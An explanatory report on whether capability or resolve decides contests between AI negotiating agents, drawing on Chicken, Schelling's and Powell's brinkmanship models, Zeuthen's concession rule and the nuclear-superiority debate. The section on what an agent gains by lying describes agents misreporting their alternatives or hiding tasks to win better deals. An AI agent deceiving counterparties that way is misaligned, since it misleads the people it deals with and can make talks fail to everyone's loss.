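# Resolve and capability when AI agents of unequal power compete

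## What capability and resolve mean in a contest

When two parties want the same thing and both lose badly if neither yields, either capability or resolve could decide the outcome. Capability is what each party can do to the other and how skillfully it uses its position. Resolve is how much risk of a shared loss each party will accept before it yields. Scholars of nuclear crises have argued for decades over which matters more. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models (LLMs), that act for a person or a firm. Companies have begun to delegate bargaining to them. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

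For example, a large retailer and a small packaging supplier might each use an AI agent to renew their contract. The old contract expires at midnight, and by 11.40 the agents have agreed on everything except $100,000 of the price. If the contract lapses, the retailer cannot ship some of its goods for weeks, and the supplier loses its largest customer. Each firm would rather concede the $100,000 than let the contract lapse, but would much prefer that the other concede.

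The supplier's agent might yield because a lapse would hurt its firm more than the retailer. The retailer's agent might also yield, because a lapse would cost far more than $100,000 and the supplier's agent seems ready to let the deadline pass.

### Leverage and skill

*Capability* is what an agent can do in a contest, and it consists of leverage and skill. *Leverage* is how much harm an agent can inflict or absorb, and how good its alternatives are if the parties reach no agreement. The retailer has more leverage because it can find packaging elsewhere, at a price, and can survive a bad month. *Skill* is how well an agent reasons, predicts and negotiates. The supplier could run a better model than the retailer, and so have more skill despite having less leverage.

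An agent can also have leverage but lack the skill to use it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with the same model playing buyer and seller so that neither side had the better negotiator. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The prompts made one side strong (good alternatives, no hurry) or weak. GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. With details of the local market in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the buyer's maximum, even when the buyer was strong. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to how agents bargain now.

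Liang and Xu compared models of different strength, which they call capability and this report would roughly call skill. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The strongest tier secured 98.9% of the available gains and never accepted a contract that lost money for one party. The weakest tier secured 91.0% and accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. Yet skill at creating gains did not guarantee a large share of them. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that one negotiating skill did not guarantee another. Their agents understood early and accurately what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better deals. An experiment that varies only leverage or only the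 model therefore tests one part of capability and may miss the other.

### Resolve and its lookalikes

*Resolve* is the highest risk of disaster an agent will accept before it yields. *Disaster* means that neither side yields and both lose heavily. An agent with a resolve of 10% holds out if it estimates the chance of disaster at 5%, and yields if its estimate rises to 15%.

In *Resolve in International Politics*, a 2019 talk for the US defence research programme SMA, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer defines resolve a little differently, as the ability to stand firm while others back down. This fits everyday usage, but it can make theories hard to test. If the evidence for an agent's resolve is that its opponent backed down, then "the more resolved side wins" is true by definition. A researcher can at least try to measure acceptable risk before the contest starts.

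Kertzer also stresses that nobody can observe resolve directly. Opponents infer it from an agent's words, acts and record, and this *displayed resolve* may differ from the agent's actual resolve. The supplier's agent may announce that it will let the contract lapse even though it has instructions to give in at 11.59. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener too, provided the other side believes it. An agent can make its threat more believable through *commitment*, an act that removes or penalises its own option to yield. The retailer could withdraw its agent's authority to pay the higher price and let the supplier's agent see that it had done so.

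It is easy to mistake several other things for resolve:

- **Stakes** are what the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, stands to gain or lose. They are a reason for resolve, but two agents working for the same supplier from the same accounts might still yield at different levels of risk. In a lecture at UCSB, Kertzer treated resolve as an interaction between the stakes of a situation and the traits of the actor. The lecture asked why France fought on after nearly a third of a million casualties at Verdun, when the United States halted its operations in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu. Stakes surely explain much of that contrast. Kertzer's book *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) adds attitudes to time and risk, concern for honour, and self-control.
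- **Patience** is willingness to bear a cost that arrives steadily. In Liang and Xu's main experiments each extra round shrinks the value of the deal a little, and nothing blows up. An agent could haggle through thirty such rounds and still fold at the first real chance of a lapse. Liang and Xu also separate the principal's true cost of delay from the patience that the principal writes into the agent's prompt. An agent can thus be more patient than its principal, and the same goes for resolve.
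- **Stubbornness** is clinging to a position whether or not anything is at risk. An agent that repeats one price for twenty messages, when either side can walk away for free, has accepted no risk of disaster at all.
- **Confidence** is a belief about the other side. If the retailer's agent holds out because it is sure the supplier will fold, it thinks it is running a risk of perhaps 1%. Show it that the true figure is 20% and it may yield at once.

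*Recklessness* is accepting more risk of disaster than the stakes of the agent or its principal justify. High resolve need not be reckless, because a firm that would lose little from a lapse can sensibly accept a high chance of one.

Finally, a *disposition* is a stable tendency, such as holding out or yielding, that persists across contests. AI models seem to have dispositions, and model size predicts them poorly. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, ran ten openly available models through Chicken, a game in which each player either dares or swerves. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters dared in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never dared. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found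 that most took few risks, with 20 scoring below 0.09 on a risk-taking index from 0 to 1.

A model may dare because it tolerates a high risk or because it expects the other player to swerve, so how often it dares does not by itself measure its resolve. Dispositions still matter, because *selection* can make one disposition common. Selection is any process that copies, trains towards, buys or deploys the agents that score best.

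### The game of Chicken

*Chicken* is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield and mutual refusal is worst for both. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove and use it to model how aggression evolves.

The last twenty minutes of the packaging negotiation fit this pattern. Suppose first that a lapse would cost each firm $450,000 and that the agents split the disputed $100,000 if both yield. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with the retailer's listed first.

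| | Supplier yields | Supplier holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer yields** | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| **Retailer holds out** | 100, 0 | −450, −450 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. This game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which neither player randomises. In one, the supplier holds out and the retailer yields. The retailer would get −450 instead of 0 if it held out too, and the supplier would get 50 instead of 100 if it yielded too. In the other, the roles are reversed.

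There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Call the probability that the supplier holds out *p*. Then:

- holding out earns the retailer 100(1 − *p*) − 450*p*, which is 100 − 550*p*;
- yielding earns it 50(1 − *p*), which is 50 − 50*p*.

The two are equal when *p* is 0.1. The same calculation applies to the supplier, so in the mixed equilibrium each agent holds out 10% of the time and the contract lapses 1% of the time. That 10% is also each firm's *risk threshold*, the probability of disaster at which holding out and yielding are equally good. This threshold depends on the payoffs. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes the mixed equilibrium of its Chicken game as specific to that game's payoffs.

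The table does not determine who yields, because the two pure equilibria are equally stable. Suppose a lapse costs the supplier $950,000 instead, while the retailer's figures stay the same. The supplier is now weaker, but this does not break the tie, because both pure equilibria survive. The retailer still does best to give in if it expects the supplier to hold out. In the mixed equilibrium, oddly, the weaker firm holds out more often. The supplier's threshold falls to 5%, so the retailer now needs to hold out only 5% of the time to keep the supplier indifferent, while the supplier still holds out 10% of the time.

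This shows that even a large gap in leverage does not determine who yields, though it probably shouldn't be treated as a forecast of how real agents behave. Something outside the payoffs has to decide who yields, such as a reputation, a visible commitment, or a shared expectation about which kind of party gives way.

### Contests that need nobody's consent

The game of Chicken applies only when one side needs the other to do something. If the retailer's existing contract let it deduct $100,000 from the next invoice, its agent would not need the supplier's agreement, and the supplier's resolve would not matter.

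Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking is brute force and depends on your strength relative to your opponent's, while making someone give is coercion and depends on what the victim fears and whether they believe compliance will spare them. In Schelling's traffic example, a bulldozer can push through a junction whatever the other drivers want, but an ordinary car can only threaten a collision, which is useless against a vehicle with nobody in it.

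Schelling adds that two sides' powers to hurt each other do not cancel out in the way opposing strengths can. The retailer's ability to ruin the supplier does not fill its own shelves if the supplier stops delivering. A much weaker party can therefore still have a threat worth fearing, and capability alone may not decide the contest.

### Three rival answers

One answer is that the stronger side wins because the weaker side has more to fear from disaster and gives way. Convention could also produce this result without changing anyone's willingness to take risks. If everybody expects the smaller firm to yield, yielding is its best choice.

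The opposite answer is that **the more determined side wins**. Once each side can hurt the other badly enough, extra strength adds little, and the agent willing to tolerate more risk wins. Schelling leaned toward this view of modern war, which he described as a contest of nerve and endurance more than of strength.

Third, **capability may work by raising resolve**. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) develops this view for nuclear crises. It starts from *brinkmanship*, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield. A state with *nuclear superiority*, a larger or more effective arsenal than its opponent's, expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of war and wins more often. Similarly, in the packaging example, if the retailer lines up a second supplier and reduces its loss from a lapse from $450,000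 to $200,000, its risk threshold rises from 10% to 20%. An agent that follows its principal's stakes will then hold out longer.

These answers are hard to tell apart in practice, because strong parties are often bold as well. They do make different predictions about what happens to one side's chance of winning when a researcher changes one thing at a time:

| Change to one side | Stronger side wins | More determined side wins | Capability raises resolve |
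|---|---|---|---|
| More leverage, both sides' resolve held fixed | Rises | No change | No change |
| More resolve, leverage held fixed | No change | Rises | Rises |
| More leverage, resolve free to adjust | Rises | No change | Rises |

Researchers could run this experiment with AI agents. They can change the payoffs in the prompt while keeping the same model, or keep the payoffs and instruct the agent to yield once the risk passes a given level. The main complication is that the opponent may see the added leverage, infer more resolve than there is, and back down for that reason, so researchers have to control what each side knows.

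Historical crises have no such controls. In a 2013 blog post, Kroenig attacked a rival study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who had found nuclear-armed states no better than others at *compellence*, the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing (deterrence uses them to stop it from starting). A reader replied that weak states avoid crises unless the odds favour them. If so, the record of crises would overstate how well weak states do. Higgins et al. report in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's own result does not hold under other reasonable coding and modelling choices. Perhaps no single answer covers every case, since *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics.

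### Why counting wins misleads

Much of this argument is about who wins, which is an incomplete measure of how well an agent does. Suppose an agent in the symmetric packaging game always holds out, and its opponents hold out 10% of the time. Over ten contests it can expect nine wins and one disaster, averaging $45,000 per contest. An agent that always yields to the same opponents never wins outright but also averages $45,000. If the opponents hold out 20% of the time, the agent that always holds out still wins eight contests in ten but loses an average of $10,000 per contest, while the agent that always yields makes $40,000.

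The size of the demand also matters. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser explains that a party making threats wants large concessions but also wants to avoid war, and larger demands carry a greater risk of war. An agent can therefore build a perfect record of successful threats by asking for very little each time.

The Granite models are a real example of boldness failing to help. In Chicken, the model that almost always dared averaged 69.6 out of a possible 100, while the two that never dared averaged 87.5 and 87.3. Mammadli and colleagues averaged these scores over matches within one pool of ten models, and the ranking could reverse in another pool. Against opponents that always swerve, the daring model would have won nearly every round.

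## How the greatest acceptable risk decides who yields

Suppose an agent has to choose between yielding now and holding out at some risk of disaster. Let W be the value it puts on winning, C the value it puts on yielding and D the value it puts on disaster, where W is the highest of the three and D the lowest. If it holds out, it gets D with probability *r* and W otherwise, so holding out is worth (1 − *r*)W + *r*D on average. Yielding is worth C. The two are equal when

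*r* = (W − C) / (W − D)

This is the agent's risk threshold. If the risk is lower than this, the agent does better to hold out. The numerator is how much worse yielding is than winning, and the denominator is the difference between the agent's best and worst outcomes. Doubling all three values, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged. A large firm and a small one can have the same threshold even if every outcome involves far more money for the large one.

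The packaging game gave each firm a threshold of 10%, but this formula gives 100/550, or about 18%, because it leaves out the possibility that both yield at the same moment. In the game, each firm still got $50,000 in that case, which made yielding more attractive. Including this possibility lowers both thresholds but does not change which agent's is higher, as long as the two would split the difference evenly.

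| Agent | W | C | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 4 | −20 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| Same agent, milder disaster | 10 | 4 | −10 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Weaker agent, more to lose by yielding | 10 | −10 | −40 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| Ruinous disaster, side one | 10 | 4 | −1000 | 6/1010 ≈ 0.0059 |
| Ruinous disaster, side two | 10 | 4 | −900 | 6/910 ≈ 0.0066 |

If superiority improves the stronger agent's disaster payoff from −20 to −10, its threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Kroenig's theory of nuclear superiority relies on this step. The weaker agent would still outlast it in either case. Disaster is worse for the weaker agent, but yielding leaves it 20 below winning, compared with only 6 for the stronger agent, so its threshold is 20/50, or 0.40. A state defending its own territory might have this much to lose by yielding, as might a supplier that could not survive the price cut. If yielding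 were worth 4 to the weaker agent, as it is to the stronger one, its threshold would be 6/50, or 0.12, the lowest of the three.

When disaster is ruinous for both sides, suffering 100 units less damage raises a side's threshold by only about 0.07 percentage points. If side one valued yielding at 3 instead of 4, its threshold would be 7/1010, about 0.0069, and it would become the more resolute side. A one-unit mistake about the value of yielding therefore matters more than a 100-unit difference in damage. The advantage can decide the contest only if both sides know all of these values very precisely.

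### The threat that leaves something to chance

An agent cannot exploit its higher threshold just by threatening certain disaster. If the other side refuses, the threatener must either yield or cause the disaster, and it prefers to yield. The other side can predict this and ignore the threat. Two nuclear states that can destroy each other both have this problem, so neither can coerce the other just by threatening certain destruction.

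In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed getting around the problem with a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes a step that may lead to disaster whether or not anybody wants it. The chance comes from accidents, false alarms, panic, third parties or flaws in how governments make decisions. A state that would never choose nuclear war can still start a limited war that might escalate into one. The danger is believable because it does not depend on the state deciding to destroy itself.

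In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who can press the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This works because a crash becomes gradually more likely as the car speeds up. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver also has to share the risk from the moment the threat begins. To make this kind of threat, a government has to do something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping control. It cannot just tell its enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

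The packaging agents could make a similar threat. If every acceptance must pass through an approval system that sometimes stalls, each minute of delay after 11.50 makes an accidental lapse more likely.

Schelling also calculated how much risk makes such a threat work. Suppose the target gets 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, 0 if it complies and −X if it is punished. It will comply if the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + X), which is the threshold formula with W = 1, C = 0 and D = −X. If X is 9, the target will comply when that probability is above 10%.

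A bigger threat would be no more persuasive, and it would do the threatener more harm if it failed. Threats can fail because a message goes astray or the threatener has misjudged its opponent. Suppose this happens one time in five, and the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds but loses 20 if the punishment is carried out. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 20, or −3.2. Threatening a risk of punishment just over 10% is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.4. The threatener should make the smaller threat, and would do better to stay silent than to make the larger one.

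Such a gamble can succeed even if it was unsafe. Schelling compares a state that provokes a crisis and avoids war to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and learns almost nothing about the danger of the next.

### Powell's auction of risk

Both sides can use Schelling's threat to apply pressure. To study who quits first and when, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) models a crisis that becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, in which each state chooses only how long to stay. A state's resolve in this model is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from prevailing, *s* the loss from submitting and *d* the loss from disaster. This is the threshold formula again, with the losses written as positive numbers.

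Suppose one state will quit when the risk reaches 4% and the other when it reaches 7%. Unless disaster strikes first, the first state quits at 4% and the second wins, after both have run a 4% risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone, including the loser, pays the second-highest bid.

Nobody should bid in such an auction if they know they will lose. So when both states know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one yields at the start and there is no crisis. They need to know only whose threshold is higher, not the exact thresholds. Crises occur when each side thinks it may well be the more resolute. If Powell is right, it is hard to learn from past crises whether resolve wins, because the clearest victories for resolve never became crises.

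Uncertainty also makes a state stop well short of the greatest risk it would accept. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk for certain victory, but staying in slightly longer only slightly improves its chance of winning. The exact figure depends on the beliefs Powell assumed, but in general a state can be quite resolute and still behave cautiously.

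A state that others believe to be resolute can push harder, because its opponents are less willing to press on. The risk is greatest when it is hard to tell which side is more resolute. In the model, the risk rises as an opponent that seemed less resolute starts to look equally resolute, and falls again once that opponent is clearly the more resolute.

Powell used the model to examine American missile defences, which would make disaster less damaging for the United States and so raise the greatest risk it would accept. A small nuclear opponent would be more likely to back down. But the United States would also press its interests harder, and unless the defences were extremely effective, this would probably increase the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the country.

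### When using more force raises the risk

In the 2003 model, states bid only with risk. Real states can also send more troops, which makes them more likely to win but may make the fighting harder to control. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this trade-off. Its main result is that the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less military power the challenger uses.

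Powell explained the reasoning in a 2012 Saltzman Institute lecture, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*. A challenger that knows it is more resolute keeps adding force until the better chance of success no longer justifies the extra risk. A challenger that knows it is less resolute holds back force to keep the crisis so stable that the defender cannot raise the risk beyond what the challenger will accept.

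Suppose the challenger will accept a risk of at most 20% and the defender at most 40%. If a full invasion could let the risk climb to 60%, the defender can push it past 20%, and the challenger has to quit. If a small border operation could never raise the risk above 15%, the defender cannot frighten the challenger away, and the local balance of forces may decide who wins. The less resolute side can therefore win if it is capable enough to succeed with a small operation.

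*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that such opportunities are rare. The challenger needs a conventional operation that will succeed within limits on its area, targets, scale and duration. It also needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, because otherwise the opponent could credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons. But limits that make an operation safer usually make it harder to win.

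The 2015 model assumes that adding force always adds risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disagrees, on the grounds that a war has more time to go wrong the longer it lasts and that evenly matched wars last longest. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war turns nuclear in Schram's model is

*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

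where *n* is the rate at which wars turn nuclear and α governs how quickly they end conventionally. With *n* = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the chance is 9.1% for evenly matched sides and 3.5% when the defender has a 90% chance of winning. A defender that is already ahead can reduce the danger by adding forces. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union may have crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively partly to avoid a long and risky conflict. However, only the defender can arm in this model, and Schram accepts that letting the challenger arm as well would sometimes undermine the results.

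Schram also finds that a greater shared nuclear risk can hurt the defender. When neither side cares very much about the prize, the extra risk may make the defender unwilling to fight for it. The defender then needs stronger conventional forces to make resistance worthwhile.

### Zeuthen's rule and software agents

In 1930, before nuclear weapons existed, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used the same ratio to predict which of two bargainers would concede next. Here W is what a bargainer would get from its own latest offer, C is what it would get from the other side's offer, and D is what it would get if talks failed. The ratio measures a bargainer's willingness to risk conflict, and the bargainer with the lower ratio concedes.

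Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin built this rule into a procedure for software agents in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). The computer scientist Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes how this "monotonic concession protocol" works for two agents:

1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. In each later round, an agent either repeats its proposal or makes a new one that is better for the other agent.
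3. They reach agreement when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would give it.
4. If neither concedes in a round, talks fail.

Under Zeuthen's rule, an agent concedes if its ratio is no higher than the other's. It concedes just enough to make the other's ratio the lower one.

Suppose the retailer's and supplier's agents are choosing between five contracts, and failure is worth 0 to each of them.

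| Contract | Value to retailer | Value to supplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 9 | 18 |

The retailer's agent opens with contract A and the supplier's with E. Accepting E would cost the retailer 8 of its 10, a ratio of 0.80. Accepting A would cost the supplier 7 of its 9, a ratio of 0.78. The supplier's ratio is lower, so its agent concedes and offers D. The ratios are now 0.50 for the retailer and 0.75 for the supplier, so the retailer's agent must concede. If it offered B, its ratio would still be lower (0.44 against 0.50), so it offers C. The ratios are then 0.29 for the retailer and 0.25 for the supplier, and the supplier's agent accepts C.

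Contract C also has the highest product of the two values. To see why, call the agents 1 and 2, their offers *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. Agent 1 concedes when

1 − *u*₁(*x*₂)/*u*₁(*x*₁) ≤ 1 − *u*₂(*x*₁)/*u*₂(*x*₂)

which rearranges to

*u*₁(*x*₁)*u*₂(*x*₁) ≤ *u*₁(*x*₂)*u*₂(*x*₂)

The agent whose offer has the lower product of the two sides' gains over having no deal therefore concedes, and both concede if the products are equal. John Harsanyi proved in 1956 that two agents following Zeuthen's rule end up at the deal with the highest product, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

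An agent has more leverage when it has a better alternative to agreement, and this form of capability also works by raising resolve. Suppose the retailer finds another supplier, an alternative worth 4 to it. Its gains over failing to agree are now 6 from contract A, 5 from B, 3 from C and 1 from D, while E is worse than walking away. Contract B now has the highest product of the two agents' gains, 5 × 4 = 20, so the retailer gets 9 instead of 7.

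### What an agent gains by lying

The retailer's agent could get contract B by falsely reporting an alternative worth 4, without finding another supplier. The retailer would gain 2 and the supplier would lose 2. The supplier's agent has the same incentive to lie. If the retailer's agent claims an alternative worth 8 and the supplier's claims one worth 7, no contract satisfies both claims. Talks then fail, even though both firms would have been better off with any of the five contracts.

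An agent can also lie about its tasks. In an example from *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006), two postal workers, Ann and Bob, each have letters for the same two addresses. If they split the addresses, whoever goes to the nearer one saves 4 units of walking and the other saves 2. Honest workers would toss a coin and expect to save 3 each. Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, so he appears to save nothing by going to the farther one. The deal with the highest product of apparent savings now sends him to the nearer address, where he also delivers the hidden letter. Bob saves 4 and Ann saves 2.

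Even honest agents can end up playing Chicken. If their ratios are equal just before agreement, Zeuthen's rule requires both to concede, although one concession would be enough. An agent that expects the other to follow the rule does better by standing firm, and if both stand firm, talks fail. Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids this problem, in which each agent makes one proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins. Agents must still report honestly what each proposal is worth to them.

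### Where the formula is a poor guide

Agents often do not know the payoffs. Zeuthen's rule requires each agent to know the other's utilities as well as its own. Powell lets states be uncertain about each other, but each still knows its own payoffs, which stay constant throughout the crisis. An AI agent may not know even its own payoffs. The supplier might tell its agent only that a lapse would be "very bad". When yielding always costs the full $100,000, the agent's threshold is 33% if it takes "very bad" to mean a loss of $200,000, but 10% if it takes it to mean $900,000.

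The risk may also be hard to control or even to estimate. In Powell's 2003 model, states cannot change how quickly the danger grows. This may matter less than it seems, because the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that states in such a model quit sooner when a crisis moves faster, so the overall risk stays the same. Risk that arrives all at once is a bigger problem. If the packaging agents can accept instantly at any time before midnight, delay creates no risk until the last moment, and the agents are again playing a one-shot game of Chicken. And when the thresholds are 0.59% and 0.66%, it is hard to believe anyone could judge the danger finely enough to act on the difference.

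Finally, the formula assumes that agents maximise expected utility. IBM's three Granite models played Chicken very differently despite facing the same payoffs. The payoffs therefore cannot explain the variation, but different expectations about their opponents might.

Some opponents may not respond to any available threat. In Schelling's hypothetical example, a high enough chance of arrest will deter burglars who steal for money but not those who steal for fun. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent may not know which kind it faces. Raising the risk would make the first kind yield but would only make disaster more likely with the second.

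## What crises between unequal states show

In theory, a state that would suffer less from a nuclear war can accept more risk of one, and so outlast its opponent. It is hard to show that this has decided real crises, because nuclear-armed states had confronted each other only about twenty times by 2001, and scholars disagree about who won several of them.

### Does the larger arsenal win?

An older view, which the political scientist Robert Jervis did much to develop, is that only resolve matters once both sides have a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In a 2013 article and his 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, Kroenig agrees that resolve decides crises but argues that a larger arsenal still adds to it. A state with a larger arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons before the enemy launches them.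 The enemy usually has fewer warheads to begin with and must aim more of them at military targets, which leaves fewer for cities.

To test this, Kroenig took 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a standard source. Some involved more than two nuclear powers, so the 20 crises contain 26 pairs of opponents. Each pair appears twice, once from each side, which makes 52 observations. A state counts as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent. It counts as a winner if it achieved its basic goals, so compromises and stalemates count as failures along with defeats. Kroenig used a regression to control for other influences, including conventional forces, second-strike capability, population and the political stakes.

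In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) reported that states with nuclear superiority won 53% of the time and inferior states 15%. With 26 observations on each side, that is roughly 14 wins against 4. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55% of the crises, and at least one inferior state did in 20%. Conventional military advantage made no clear difference among nuclear-armed states. The article also found some evidence that political stakes shape outcomes, as a theory based on resolve would predict, but the evidence that nuclear superiority matters was stronger.

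Kroenig writes that he began the project expecting to find no effect, and worked out the theory after the correlation surprised him. Many good theories start this way, but the twenty crises that prompted this one cannot also serve as an independent test of it, and few new crises have occurred since.

### Threats from nuclear-armed states

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. Among more than 200 military compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, those from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser had built this dataset because the standard ones do not separate compellence from deterrence, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* explains.

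Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest, and that using one as punishment would badly damage the attacker's own interests even if the victim could not hit back. A state with enough tanks can take a disputed province if its neighbour refuses to hand it over, but a nuclear weapon would destroy the province. A nuclear threat is therefore hard to believe, even though the threatened damage is enormous.

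Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, gives the raw success rates for 210 threats. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, or 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the success rate was just 16%. This last figure counts most against the view that leverage decides contests, because a nuclear monopoly is about as much leverage as a state can have.

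Most of these nuclear-armed states never mentioned their nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of the same book, notes that states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats alongside compellent demands. So we can learn little from the low success rate about what happens when a state openly threatens nuclear use. It is better evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage in every dispute, even when the owner doesn't mention them.

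The two studies differ in almost everything except their subject:

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 compellent threats by any state |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller arsenal | Nuclear-armed challengers against other challengers |
| Success means | The state achieved its basic goals | The target met the demand |
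| Success rates | 53% and 15% | 20% and 32% |

Both could be right. Nuclear weapons might not help a state coerce a non-nuclear neighbour, while having more of them than a nuclear rival helps it stand firm.

The researchers did not settle for this when they debated their findings on a political science blog in 2013. Kroenig mainly objected that the rival dataset gave unbelievable results. Tables in its online appendix seemed to show that states with weaker conventional forces were better at coercion, and in 10 of 29 statistical models nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly less likely to succeed. Kroenig (2013) concluded that the coding must favour weak states. A reader of the appendix replied that the conventional balance was significant at the usual 5% level in only one of 69 models, so there was no anomaly to explain. Kroenig counted seven models in which it was significant, without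 saying at what level. Neither count shows that the data are wrong, because there may be reasons unrelated to coding why weak states do well in the disputes that enter a dataset.

Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that superior states in Kroenig's data won only about half their crises. This objection is weak because superior states should be compared with inferior ones, which won far less often. They also argued that allies' arsenals should be counted together, and found that superiority no longer had a significant effect when they were combined. Kroenig answered with the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling the United States, which then pressed them to withdraw, so it makes little sense to credit them with American warheads. Kroenig seems right about Suez, though an ally's arsenal surely has some effect in other crises.

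They also disagreed about whether compellence can be separated from deterrence. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was compelling the Soviet Union if the status quo already included Soviet missiles in Cuba, but deterring it if the status quo was the situation before they arrived. Kroenig therefore preferred to study every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

### A fragile result

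Higgins et al. reanalysed Kroenig's data and first checked how certain his result was. The two observations from each pair of opponents are not independent, because if the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union cannot also have beaten the United States. Kroenig grouped the observations to account for this, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing the error raised the p-value for superiority from about 0.003 to 0.039. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if superiority made no difference.) A further correction for the small number of groups raised it to 0.072, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

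On its own, this result should not change anyone's mind much. A p-value of 0.072 is weaker evidence than Kroenig reported, but it is hardly evidence that superiority has no effect.

The coding of individual crises is a bigger worry. Kroenig had counted the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, relying on Henry Kissinger's memoirs. The original dataset coded it as a stalemate, and Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. France appeared as a nuclear power with an arsenal of zero in the 1961 Berlin crisis. The United States appeared as a party to a Congo crisis in which it mainly helped Belgium with a rescue mission. Higgins and colleagues also doubted that anyone could tell whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in 1999 and 2001.

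They then ran simulations that adopted each of their revisions at random with some probability. Even when that probability was only about 5%, superiority was no longer significant at the looser cut-off of 0.10. The corrected result was already close to that cut-off, so this is less damning than it sounds. When the simulations left the India–Pakistan coding unchanged, the probability had to reach about 20% before superiority lost significance. When they reverted only the outcomes of the 1969 clash and the Korean War, it had to reach about 50%.

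Recoding the data cannot separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of conventional superiority. The side with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces in all but two observations, which came from the crises over Angola and Afghanistan. The data contain no democracy with stronger conventional forces and a smaller nuclear arsenal. A regression can still produce a separate estimate for nuclear superiority, but only by extrapolating to cases that never existed, and different reasonable models give different results for those cases.

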